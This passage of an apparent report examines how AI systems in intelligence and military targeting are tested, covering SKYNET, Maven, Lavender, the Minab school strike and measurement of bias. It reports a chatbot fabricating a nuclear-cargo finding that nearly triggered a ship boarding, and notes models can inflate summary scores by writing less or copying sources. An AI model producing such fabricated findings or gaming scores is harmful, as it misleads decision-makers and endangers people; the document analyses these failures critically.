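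The analysts took the 21 phones already under surveillance as a sign that they were "on the right track". Chance alone would be expected to produce only 0.64, so the scores were clearly related to whom the NSA already suspected. But suspicion isn't ground truth, the independently established answer against which testers score an output. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist Al Qaeda Member* (2015), the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have come from the reports that supplied the extra training examples. If so, their high scores would be little evidence that the model could find anyone new.

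The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, and give him a terrorism watch list number. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda may well travel and make calls as a courier does, so this looks like a false positive, but it counted as a success if success meant finding people already under suspicion. The watch list number suggests that the government had suspected him before SKYNET scored him, which would mean the model repeated an existing mistake.

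It is unclear what the NSA did with the scores. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) relayed an Ars Technica report that the method might have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes the dispute that followed, in which Patrick Ball, a data scientist, strongly criticised the method and Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET to choose targets. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was speaking of metadata in general.

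According to Just Security, the scores were more likely one of several inputs to human decisions than the sole basis for strikes. A second NSA presentation, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, is consistent with this, since it lists courier models alongside simpler searches, such as for phones that only receive calls. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions. The 99,000 figure is therefore the number of innocent phones that would have scored above one possible threshold in an early experiment, not a count of people whom the agency watched or killed. Most false alarms would have done little harm if an analyst spent five minutes checking each name, but even the lower rate would have been indefensible if a high score had been enough for a strike.

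### Thresholds and unequal costs

Ish and colleagues sort AI systems by what happens to their output next, because that determines what an error costs. They distinguish four roles:

| Role | Example | Main cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Information prioritisation | Ranks reports for an analyst | Wasted reading time, or a useful report that nobody opens |
| Collection support | Points a satellite at a site | Wasted sensor time, or a target that nobody photographs |
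| Automated analysis | Translates or summarises a call | A false picture of events |
| Evaluation support | Scores reports for quality | Poor decisions about programmes and staff |

One system can have several roles. SKYNET's scores would serve as information prioritisation if analysts used them to decide whose records to read, and as collection support if they led directly to new wiretaps.

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more launchers and raises more false alarms. The figures below are invented for the million tiles, and assume that an analyst needs 30 seconds per alert:

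| Threshold | Launchers found | False alarms | Precision | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 300 | 17% | 3 hours |
| 0.7 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.5 | 97 | 80,000 | 0.1% | 667 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 2.7 hours of work for each additional launcher found, while lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 adds about 83 hours for each. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what a missed launcher could do and what else the analysts would do with the time.

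If someone can put numbers on the costs, there is a simple rule. Raise an alert when the probability p that the target is real satisfies:

> p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the unit should check anything with a probability above 1%. This rule requires a calibrated probability, not a raw score. It also requires comparable estimates of the harm from each error, which Ish and colleagues doubt intelligence agencies can usually supply. For example, a false missile warning disrupts a base's work, whereas a missed attack kills people. Even so, every threshold implies a judgment about how bad each error is. A unit that ignores everything below 50% is treating the two errors as equally bad, even if no one intended that.

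Ish and colleagues avoid pricing misses by asking how many useful items an analyst will find in the time available. In their example, 10,000 images arrive each day, ten are useful, and the analyst can review 100. An analyst who picks images at random will find one useful image every ten days. The study then compares two imaginary systems:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Useful images found per day |
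|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 62% | 2% | 98% | 3 |
| System 2 | 10% | 1% | 99% | 1 |

System 1 flags about 206 images, six of them useful. The analyst has time to review about half and finds three of the useful ones. System 2 flags about 101 images, one of them useful. System 2 is more accurate, but the analyst finds only a third as many useful images with it, so an agency that chose by accuracy would buy the less useful system.

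Under a mild assumption, the best threshold in this model flags exactly as many items as the analyst can review. With a higher threshold, the analyst runs out of flagged items and has to pick at random from the rest, while a lower one adds weaker candidates to the flagged items. A unit that loses half its staff should therefore raise its threshold, even though the software hasn't changed.

The study acknowledges that its model leaves out a lot. The model treats every item as either useful or useless, although one report may be critical and another only interesting. It assumes that analysts can't tell anything about a report before reading it. It also suits a daily batch of images better than a warning system, where an alert may arrive at any moment. At a threshold of 0.7, ten launchers go unseen however well the unit uses its 84 hours, so using analysts' time efficiently doesn't show that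 the remaining risk is acceptable.

Software that matches the human error rate can still make more mistakes in total. Ish and colleagues imagine an agency that replaces human reviewers, who check a sample of intelligence products for objectivity, with software that checks all of them. Even if the false positive rate stays the same, more analysts will receive undeserved bad marks because the software reviews more products.

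### How many test cases are enough?

If a detector finds 90 of 100 launchers in a test, its true recall could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. Finding 900 of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 88% to 92%. In a similar example from Ish and colleagues, a system that labels 72 of 100 images correctly might have a true accuracy of 67.5% and have been lucky with about five images.

A perfect test result also leaves room for error, as with the 50 clean citations. As a rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, so 300 clean trials support a rate below about 1%. The million tiles would require a false positive rate below 0.01% for a precision near 50%, and showing that would take about 30,000 launcher-free tiles with no false alarms.

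The false positive rate is measured on tiles without launchers and recall on tiles with them, so a test with 100,000 empty tiles and seven launchers measures the false positive rate well and recall very badly. The NSA was in roughly this position with its couriers. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem. In the launcher example, a random 10,000 tiles would contain one launcher on average, and finding 100 would mean labelling the whole million.

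Splitting a test into categories also raises the chance that at least one result is misleading. If a system identifies ten types of tank and the tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for each, Ish and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one interval missing the true value can be as high as 40%. A buyer who sees one surprisingly good result among the ten should therefore want a fresh test on that type of tank before relying on the result. Statisticians can correct for the number of intervals, but the corrected intervals are wider.

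### Why the truth is hard to get

These calculations assume that the tester knows which tiles contain launchers. In fields other than intelligence, testers can often find out the truth, as when a hospital follows up its patients. But an adversary hides its launchers, and an agency may learn where they are only from a defector whose reports the testing team isn't cleared to read.

Delay also makes error rates hard to measure, because the agency may have replaced a model before anyone can score its forecasts. Acting on a warning can change the outcome. If a government reinforces its border after a warning and no attack follows, nobody can easily tell whether the warning was false or the reinforcements deterred the attack.

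Selective follow-up is harder to notice, because it makes the agency's record look good. Analysts usually check only alerts, so they learn about false alarms but not misses. They also check the most promising alerts first. Suppose they have time to check only the 200 highest-scoring of the 10,089 alerts, and find 60 launchers. The unit's files then show a precision of 30%, although the precision across all alerts is 0.9%. If the developers retrain the detector on those files, it will learn mostly from launchers it could already recognise.

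Randomly sampling the tiles that raised no alert is a poor way to measure missed targets when targets are very rare. The 989,911 unflagged tiles contain ten launchers, so a random sample of 1,000 would include one about 1% of the time. Sampling more heavily from tiles that scored just below the alert threshold improves the odds. A tester can also insert images of known launchers into the live stream and count how many the detector flags. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of launcher that someone has already photographed.

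Another method compares two independent searches. If one search finds 90 launchers, another finds 80, and 72 appear in both, the first search found 90% of the second one's launchers. The first search's recall is probably about 90%, which implies about 100 launchers in total. If both searches miss launchers under camouflage netting, the true total is higher and recall is lower than the estimate.

Testers who can't get representative data often use whatever is available. Ish and colleagues describe how privacy has limited the testing of spam filters, since few people will share personal email. One of the larger public collections consists of work email from the energy company Enron, released after its fraud. A filter that does well on those messages may do worse on email between relatives. Likewise, a launcher detector tested on photographs of military parades, which mostly show clean vehicles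 in good light, may do worse on other images.

### How a test result ages

A test result can become outdated if the world changes after the test data are collected. An adversary might field a new launcher that the detector recognises only 40% of the time, compared with 90% for the old one. Once half the fleet is new, recall falls to 65%. Running the original test again would still give 90%, because its images show only old launchers, so the tester has to collect recent images to measure the drop.

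The detector's output may not reveal the change. In the million tiles, hits would fall from 90 to 65, and nobody would notice a drop of 25 among about 10,000 alerts. Where false alarms are rare enough for the drop to show, an analyst might conclude that the adversary had withdrawn some launchers. People adapt too. For example, a courier who learns that an agency looks for frequent SIM changes can keep the same SIM.

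Ish and colleagues recommend retesting as part of regular maintenance. They also warn that a system that keeps learning may not keep improving. In some kinds of model, performance improves, then worsens, then improves again as training continues, so a system may perform worse this month than it did last month. The unit should also recheck how people use the system, because a detector bought to help analysts decide what to read may later be used to direct drones.

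Listing the test date next to each error rate helps, but no single expiry period suits every system. A test on bridges may stay valid for years because bridges change slowly, while a test on an armed group's slang could be out of date within weeks.

### Scoring generated text

A summary can contain twenty correct statements and one disastrous error, so a single score for the whole text is not very informative. Testers can instead split the summary into claims and score each one. The sentence "a shopkeeper says the general left the capital on Tuesday with two aides" contains at least four claims: the general left, he left on Tuesday, two aides went with him, and the information comes from a shopkeeper. If a summary gets only the day wrong, three of the four are still correct.

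The checker compares each claim with the source and marks it as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. To catch omissions, someone also has to list the facts that a good summary should contain. That person should read only the source, because it is easy to overlook a missing fact after reading a fluent summary. Two scores follow:

> Claim precision = supported claims / all claims in the summary
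>
> Fact recall = required facts included / all required facts

For example, a summary might make 20 claims, of which the cable supports 18, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other. If the list has 12 required facts and the summary includes nine, claim precision is 90% and fact recall is 75%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 90% even though the summary left out a quarter of what the analyst needed. The false positive rate has no equivalent here, because nobody can count the false claims the summary could have made but didn't.

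Either score alone is easy to inflate. A model can raise claim precision by writing less or by adding safe statements, such as the date of the cable, and it can raise fact recall by copying most of the source. Reporting both scores with the summary's length makes this inflation easy to see. Testers should also record serious errors separately, since omitting the word "not" matters more than misspelling a street name.

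Testers need to score whether the source supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true, since a faithful summary of a false report is still false. A draft assessment makes claims about the world, so testers eventually have to compare those claims with events.

Two hundred claims from ten summaries are weaker evidence than two hundred claims from two hundred summaries, because misunderstanding one cable can make every claim about it wrong. The tester should sample many documents and calculate the uncertainty from the number of documents rather than the number of claims. Another language model can do much of the matching cheaply, as long as people score a sample by hand to measure how often the model is wrong.

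A summarising model's omissions are hard to measure when the omitted information is rare. Suppose one cable in a thousand contains a warning of an attack, and the model drops such warnings half the time. A random test of 300 cables has about a 74% chance of containing no warnings at all, so the model could pass with excellent average scores. Testers therefore need to add cables with warnings, place the warnings in the middle of dull reporting, where real ones may appear, and report recall for those cables separately.

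## How often have AI systems and human analysts been wrong?

Intelligence agencies rarely publish the results of tests like these. The public record consists mostly of a few accuracy figures reported in the press in 2024 and accounts of individual failures, several of them from the 2026 war with Iran. How far a figure can be trusted depends on who measured it, on what sample, and whether anyone else could check it.

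### Project Maven and the analysts it was compared with

The best-known comparison between software and analysts involves Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure dropped below 30%.

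By these figures, Maven made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts (40% against 16%). The Pentagon had no obvious reason to make its own programme look bad, which makes the figures more credible. But accuracy figures alone don't show how often an alert is wrong.

Maven's overall 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the objects appeared in bad conditions. If a quarter did, and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 70% right in good conditions to average 60%. If half did, it must have got 90% right in good conditions, which is better than the analysts' overall 84%. The analysts' 84% is an average too, and cloud hides vehicles from people as well as from software, so these numbers don't show that a unit should send all its bad-weather images to people.

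A comparison per object also leaves out how many images are examined. If analysts had time to look at a tenth of the images, with 84% accuracy they would correctly identify about 8% of all the objects. Software that examined every image would identify 60%, but would also raise an unknown number of false alarms.

The two rates also do not show how well an analyst would do with Maven's help. The software may have been right about every object the analysts got wrong, or it may have been wrong about all of them, in which case 16% of the objects would have no correct answer from either. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require testing analysts and software together on the same images.

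Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer whom Livingstone interviewed, said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's impression of different equipment, so it only weakly supports the Pentagon's figures, though Matviyuk has experience of an enemy who hides.

The 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest, because image recognition has improved and "Maven" now refers to a much larger system. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes how to do it. An error rate for labelling objects in images covers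 only one component of that system. A strike recommendation can also be wrong because a database entry is out of date or a summary is incomplete.

Accounts of the Iran campaign cover Maven's speed more than its accuracy. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief credits AI with helping support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, but gives no error rate. Livingstone was still relying on the 2024 data in March 2026.

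### Lavender's 90%

In April 2024, The Guardian and +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the Israeli military was using a program called Lavender to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list reportedly had as many as 37,000 names.

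Sources told +972 that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly, according to the magazine's text as reposted by iSideWith. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Until then, it had used them only as an auxiliary aid.

If that account is accurate, the test had a sensible design, because a random sample of the system's actual output measures precision under the conditions of use. If the sample was 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 86% to 93%. On a list of 37,000, between about 2,600 and 5,100 people would have been listed by mistake. This estimate holds only if the sample came from the same list. If the army later lowered the score needed to get onto the list, the share of mistakes would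 probably have risen.

It is less clear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 describes 90% accuracy in identifying an "affiliation with Hamas", and Fortune in identifying "militants". Hamas also governed Gaza, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. Fortune adds that the data behind the system included some civil defence workers. If the staff checked names against the records used to train Lavender, they may have confirmed its mistakes instead of finding them. The SKYNET analysts had a similar problem when they counted existing suspects as successes.

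All of this comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose account Fortune could not verify. The test results are not public, so outsiders cannot check the sample size or how the staff decided each case. The 90% figure is best treated as a credible press report of an internal test, which is weaker evidence than a published test but stronger than a vendor's claim.

The sources also said that people did little to remove the errors. One of them spent 20 seconds on each target and called the human role a "rubber stamp", according to The Conversation. Fortune reports that the check mostly consisted of confirming that the target was a man. Such a check can't catch a man whom Lavender has wrongly linked to Hamas. If ten names in every hundred were wrong and two of those ten belonged to women, removing the two would lower the error rate from 10% to about 8%.

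The Israeli military disputes that picture of the review. In a response quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. According to Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, it did not deny that Lavender exists. Both accounts could be true, because the military describes what analysts are required to do, while the sources describe what they did. Records of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would help show whether analysts met the requirement.

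### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times.

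The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite imagery showed the change of use. The Washington Post (2026) found that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note never reached commanders because it was recorded in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery in use was seven years old.

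Stale entries in the target database were a problem well before language models arrived. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Reporters have disagreed about AI's part in the strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti concluded that human analysts had missed the changes and that AI probably would not have.

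AI has a larger role in Bloomberg's later account of the Pentagon's own inquiry. According to the Straits Times version, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, also based on Bloomberg's account, reports that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error.

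These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People left a wrong entry in a database, and others may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. In that case, AI could have contributed to the strike without misidentifying anything.

The claims about AI differ a great deal in how well the evidence supports them:

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
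| Outdated target data contributed to the strike | Well supported by satellite imagery and several news investigations |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated data | Unnamed officials describing an unreleased inquiry |
| An AI system chose the school as a target | Unproven |
| An AI check would have prevented the strike | Plausible, but untested |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) states that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Reports also differ on what the language model Claude did. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The two outlets may be describing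 the same function in different words, and neither account shows that Claude suggested the school.

The fourth claim has some support. An internet search could have found the school, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The military also has computer vision software that compares old and new satellite images. But human reviewers usually requested this comparison only after noticing something odd, and reviewers with old information had little reason to suspect anything. Nobody has established whether they requested one for Minab. To estimate the value of running the software on every target, a tester could mix a few hundred sites whose use is known to have changed with unchanged ones, then count how many changes it finds and how many false alerts it raises.

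The official findings could resolve much of this, but the Pentagon has not released them. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had yet to accept blame directly, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. The Iranian outlet ABNA, summarizing a Newsweek analysis in *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), reported that the results were still unannounced about nine months into the war.

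Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on the city of Lamerd that killed 22 people. This legal conclusion doesn't settle what AI contributed.

The public evidence doesn't support blaming AI for targeting errors across the campaign, although the Arms Control Association notes that some critics have done so. Early in the war, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven. The later reporting on Minab gives detail about only one strike among thousands.

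### The Chinese ship

In a second case from the same war, AI itself reportedly made the error. In spring 2026, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. CNN broke the story in September, relying on four anonymous sources, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

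According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence together with open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that this put the finding in the standard format that military decision-makers are used to trusting.

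The formatting step may have done as much damage as the original mistake. A chatbot's guess about a line in a manifest looks tentative on the analyst's screen, but it looks like an agency's work once it is in a standard report. If the report had included a source descriptor such as "a chatbot inferred the cargo from the manifest, and no analyst has checked", readers would have known from the start what they eventually discovered for themselves.

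The evidence that the report was false is fairly good but incomplete. One source called it "entirely false", and the military's decision to stop is consistent with that, but CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. It also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, so a buyer can't use the case to judge any particular model. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence came from, did not respond to CNN.

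Checking caught the mistake in this case, though very late, and the Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with finding it. One source told CNN that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools became common. That suggests the ship error was not unique, but it doesn't show whether such errors affect one report in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

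### Comparing forecasts

The errors about the school and the ship both concerned the present. Analysts also make forecasts, and these seem easy to compare with AI forecasts because both can be stated as probabilities and checked against what happens. Public forecasting tournaments compare people and models in this way. A typical question might be, "Will the two governments sign a ceasefire by 31 December?" It has a deadline, an agreed way to settle the answer, and plenty of news coverage for forecasters to read.

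Some intelligence questions resemble those in forecasting tournaments, and a good tournament record is useful evidence about a model's ability to answer them. Many others don't. A minister may ask what a general intends, which may never become public, or how a government would react if talks collapsed, which can't be scored unless they do. The best evidence may also be a secret report from a single informant of doubtful honesty, and skill at combining newspaper articles doesn't show that a model can judge that informant.

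Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. If 10% of the events in one set happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, without knowing which events will happen. If half the events in another set happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. An analyst who scores 0.15 on the second set has shown skill, while a model that scores 0.09 on the first may have none.

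Analysts usually forecast in words, which also makes their accuracy harder to measure. An analyst who thinks an event has a 79% chance will call it "likely" under the American standard. A researcher may then score "likely" as 67.5%, the middle of its range. If the event happens, the analyst's Brier score is 0.106 instead of 0.044. Part of the gap between analysts and a model that states exact percentages could therefore come from converting words to numbers.

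Testing models on past events can overstate their accuracy, because a model may have read about the outcome during training or found it through a search tool that returns articles written afterwards. The safest test is to give analysts and models the same open questions and documents on the same day, and to record both sets of answers before anyone knows the outcome.

### Why the known cases don't give an error rate

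Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. People can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because they can count crashes and miles driven for both. For military targeting, the public knows about some of the errors but has almost no information on how many targeting decisions were made in total.

One known bad target out of 13,000 would be an error rate of 0.008%, but that figure counts only known errors, so it doesn't show how often the target data was wrong. If 99.9% of the entries had been correct, 13 would still have been wrong. A strike on an abandoned warehouse that the database listed as a barracks may kill nobody and go unreported. Minab became known because so many children died and journalists could compare public satellite images.

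Reported cases also probably understate misses more than false alarms. A false alarm that sends troops towards a Chinese ship has witnesses, who may later talk to reporters. If a chatbot dismissed a real weapons shipment as machine parts, nobody would notice unless the weapons turned up later. Most successes go unreported too, because an agency whose software finds a hidden launcher will usually want to keep that secret.

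Public interest in AI could bias the count in either direction. Journalists have a reason to look for AI in a failure, and officials may find it convenient to blame a machine for a decision people made. A vendor or an agency that has invested heavily in a system has a reason to play down its role. If an analyst pastes a chatbot's answer into a report without mentioning it, nobody else may know that AI was involved.

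An agency could learn far more about its error rate from a random sample of its own records than from famous failures. Suppose it drew 300 entries at random from a list of 13,000 targets, checked each against recent imagery and public sources, and found three that were wrong. The estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 27 to 376 wrong entries on the whole list. The range is wide, but a commander could act on it before approving strikes.

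## How can analysts find bias that comes from the training data?

A random sample of target records gives an error rate, but an agency also needs to know which direction the errors tend to go. If staff rarely revisit old entries, barracks that have since become schools will stay on a list of military sites, so the list's errors will tend to put civilians on it. Bias here means systematic error in a known direction. Random errors partly cancel out when an analyst adds up many outputs, but biased errors don't. A detector that misses ten launchers and reports ten that aren't there still produces the right total, but one that mostly misses launchers will produce a total that is too low every time.

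People also use "bias" to mean unfairness. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes between bias measured against the real world and bias measured against an ideal world. Machine learning researchers mostly study the second kind, because people deserve equal treatment whatever their sex or race. For judgments about states, Choi and colleagues prefer the first. Intelligence analysts should too, because some governments are more likely than others to invade their neighbours, and a model that rated them all equally likely would be wrong.

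### How bias gets into a model

The most obvious source of bias is unrepresentative collection. Agencies photograph the places they already watch, preferably under clear skies, so a detector trained on their archive has had few examples of snow or cloud. Text has similar gaps. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests that language models may favour escalation in war games because scholars of international relations mostly write about how nations escalate, a hypothesis the paper says still needs testing.

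Languages with little text are an extreme case, because whoever publishes most of that text has a large influence on what a model learns. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, describes several languages in which one state's media dominate the available sources.

Faulty labels are harder to spot. If the people who labelled the training images marked every long vehicle under netting as a launcher, the detector will learn to do the same. If the same people labelled the test images, the detector's mistakes will count as successes. Past assessments cause the same problem when developers use them as correct answers. A model trained on American assessments of Iraq up to 2002 would have learned that stories like Curveball's indicate a weapons programme.

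The last route is feedback, which occurs when an agency uses a model's alerts to decide where to look next. Suppose launchers are equally common in the north and the south, but the detector finds 90% of those photographed in the north and 60% in the south. If the agency divides its next satellite passes in proportion to the alerts, the north gets 60% of them. If it repeats this each month, and alerts rise in line with passes, the north's share rises to 69% and then 77%. The archive will then make it look as if the launchers are in the north. The agency can prevent this by assigning some passes at random.

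### Asking where the data came from

The first step is to ask the developer where the training data came from and what it lacks. An analyst needs to know who collected it, where and when, with which sensors and in which languages, who labelled it and under what instructions, and whether old assessments were used as the correct answers. Gaps in the data matter more than its size. Knowing that a dataset has no images of snow, for example, is much more informative than knowing that it has two million images. Hughes and colleagues propose that formal accreditation include a record of a system's inherent bias and the steps taken against it.

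Commercial developers often won't say what their training data contains. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) points out that companies such as OpenAI do not disclose their data sources, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Chinese text came from state-controlled outlets. An agency can still ask for details that reveal fewer trade secrets, such as each language's share of the text, the latest date covered and which websites the developer removed. Some developers publish this kind of information. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a model's training data, including websites sanctioned under EU law.

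If the vendor refuses, the agency can demand access for its own cleared testers as a condition of purchase, or choose a model with documented data, even if it is somewhat less accurate. The agency can also look for gaps without seeing the data by asking the model factual questions about each region and period and comparing the scores. The output tests below don't require the training data either. They can show that a model is biased in a particular use, though usually not why, so the agency should use the model only in ways it has tested.

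Full disclosure of the training text wouldn't settle the question either. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict vast amounts of text, and post-training uses sample answers and ratings to shape how it responds. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven open models before and after post-training. Each model read short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably.

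Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Post-training shifted all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no significant preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

The title claims more than this evidence supports. The models were small, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.03). The paper acknowledges that the models may have had leanings before post-training that a multiple-choice question didn't reveal.

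Other work points to the training text as a source of bias. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. They also found more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, although that result is only a correlation.

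Training text may supply biased associations, and post-training may determine which of them appear in a model's answers. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) called for ways to separate bias due to a developer's guardrails from bias due to the data. One way is to compare the model before and after post-training, but analysts can do this only when the developer releases both versions. A request for information should therefore also cover post-training, including who rated the answers and what instructions they had.

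### Scoring each group separately

The second step is to break the test results down by region, language, sensor and period. A detector that gets 96% of 900 desert images and 56% of 100 snow images right has an overall accuracy of 92%. In a region where half the images show snow, its accuracy would be 76%.

The gap reveals a weakness, but it counts as bias only if the errors lean one way. These invented results do, assuming that half the images of each kind contain one launcher:

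| | Desert | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 900 | 100 |
| Correct | 864 | 56 |
| Launchers missed | 18 | 40 |
| False alarms | 18 | 4 |

The detector's missed launchers and false alarms balance in the desert, but in snow it finds only 10 of 50 launchers. An analyst who relies on its counts would wrongly conclude that launchers withdraw every winter and return every spring.

Once analysts know the direction of a bias, they can correct for it, but only roughly. If the detector correctly finds 12 launchers in snow and its recall there is 20%, there are probably about 60. But the test included only 50 launchers in snow, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 11% to 33%, and the true number could be from about 36 to 107.

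Groups also overlap. If all the snow images came from one old satellite, the sensor may be causing the errors instead of the snow, and the tester needs snow images from a newer satellite to find out. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four regions, three sensors and four periods make 48 combinations, and 1,000 test images would leave about 21 for each. The unit has to decide in advance which combinations matter to its work and collect extra images for those.

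Comparing the detector with imagery specialists helps to separate bias from difficulty. If the specialists get 58% of the same snow images right, the images are probably hard. If they get 90%, the detector is missing something that people can see, and a lack of snow in its training data is a likely reason. Analysts need to make the same comparison before they attribute Maven's reported drop in bad weather to training.

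### Changing only the country's name

Language models rarely sort images into neat groups, but testers can change one attribute of a question at a time. They keep the facts, swap the country's name and see whether the answer changes. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two technical policies from 0 to 100. One policy was a shared customs platform, and the other was a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. The text stayed the same except for the government said to support it. He ran the test once asking only for a number and once asking for a short justification as well. The average scores were:

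| Model | US, number only | China, number only | Russia, number only | US, with reasons | China, with reasons | Russia, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

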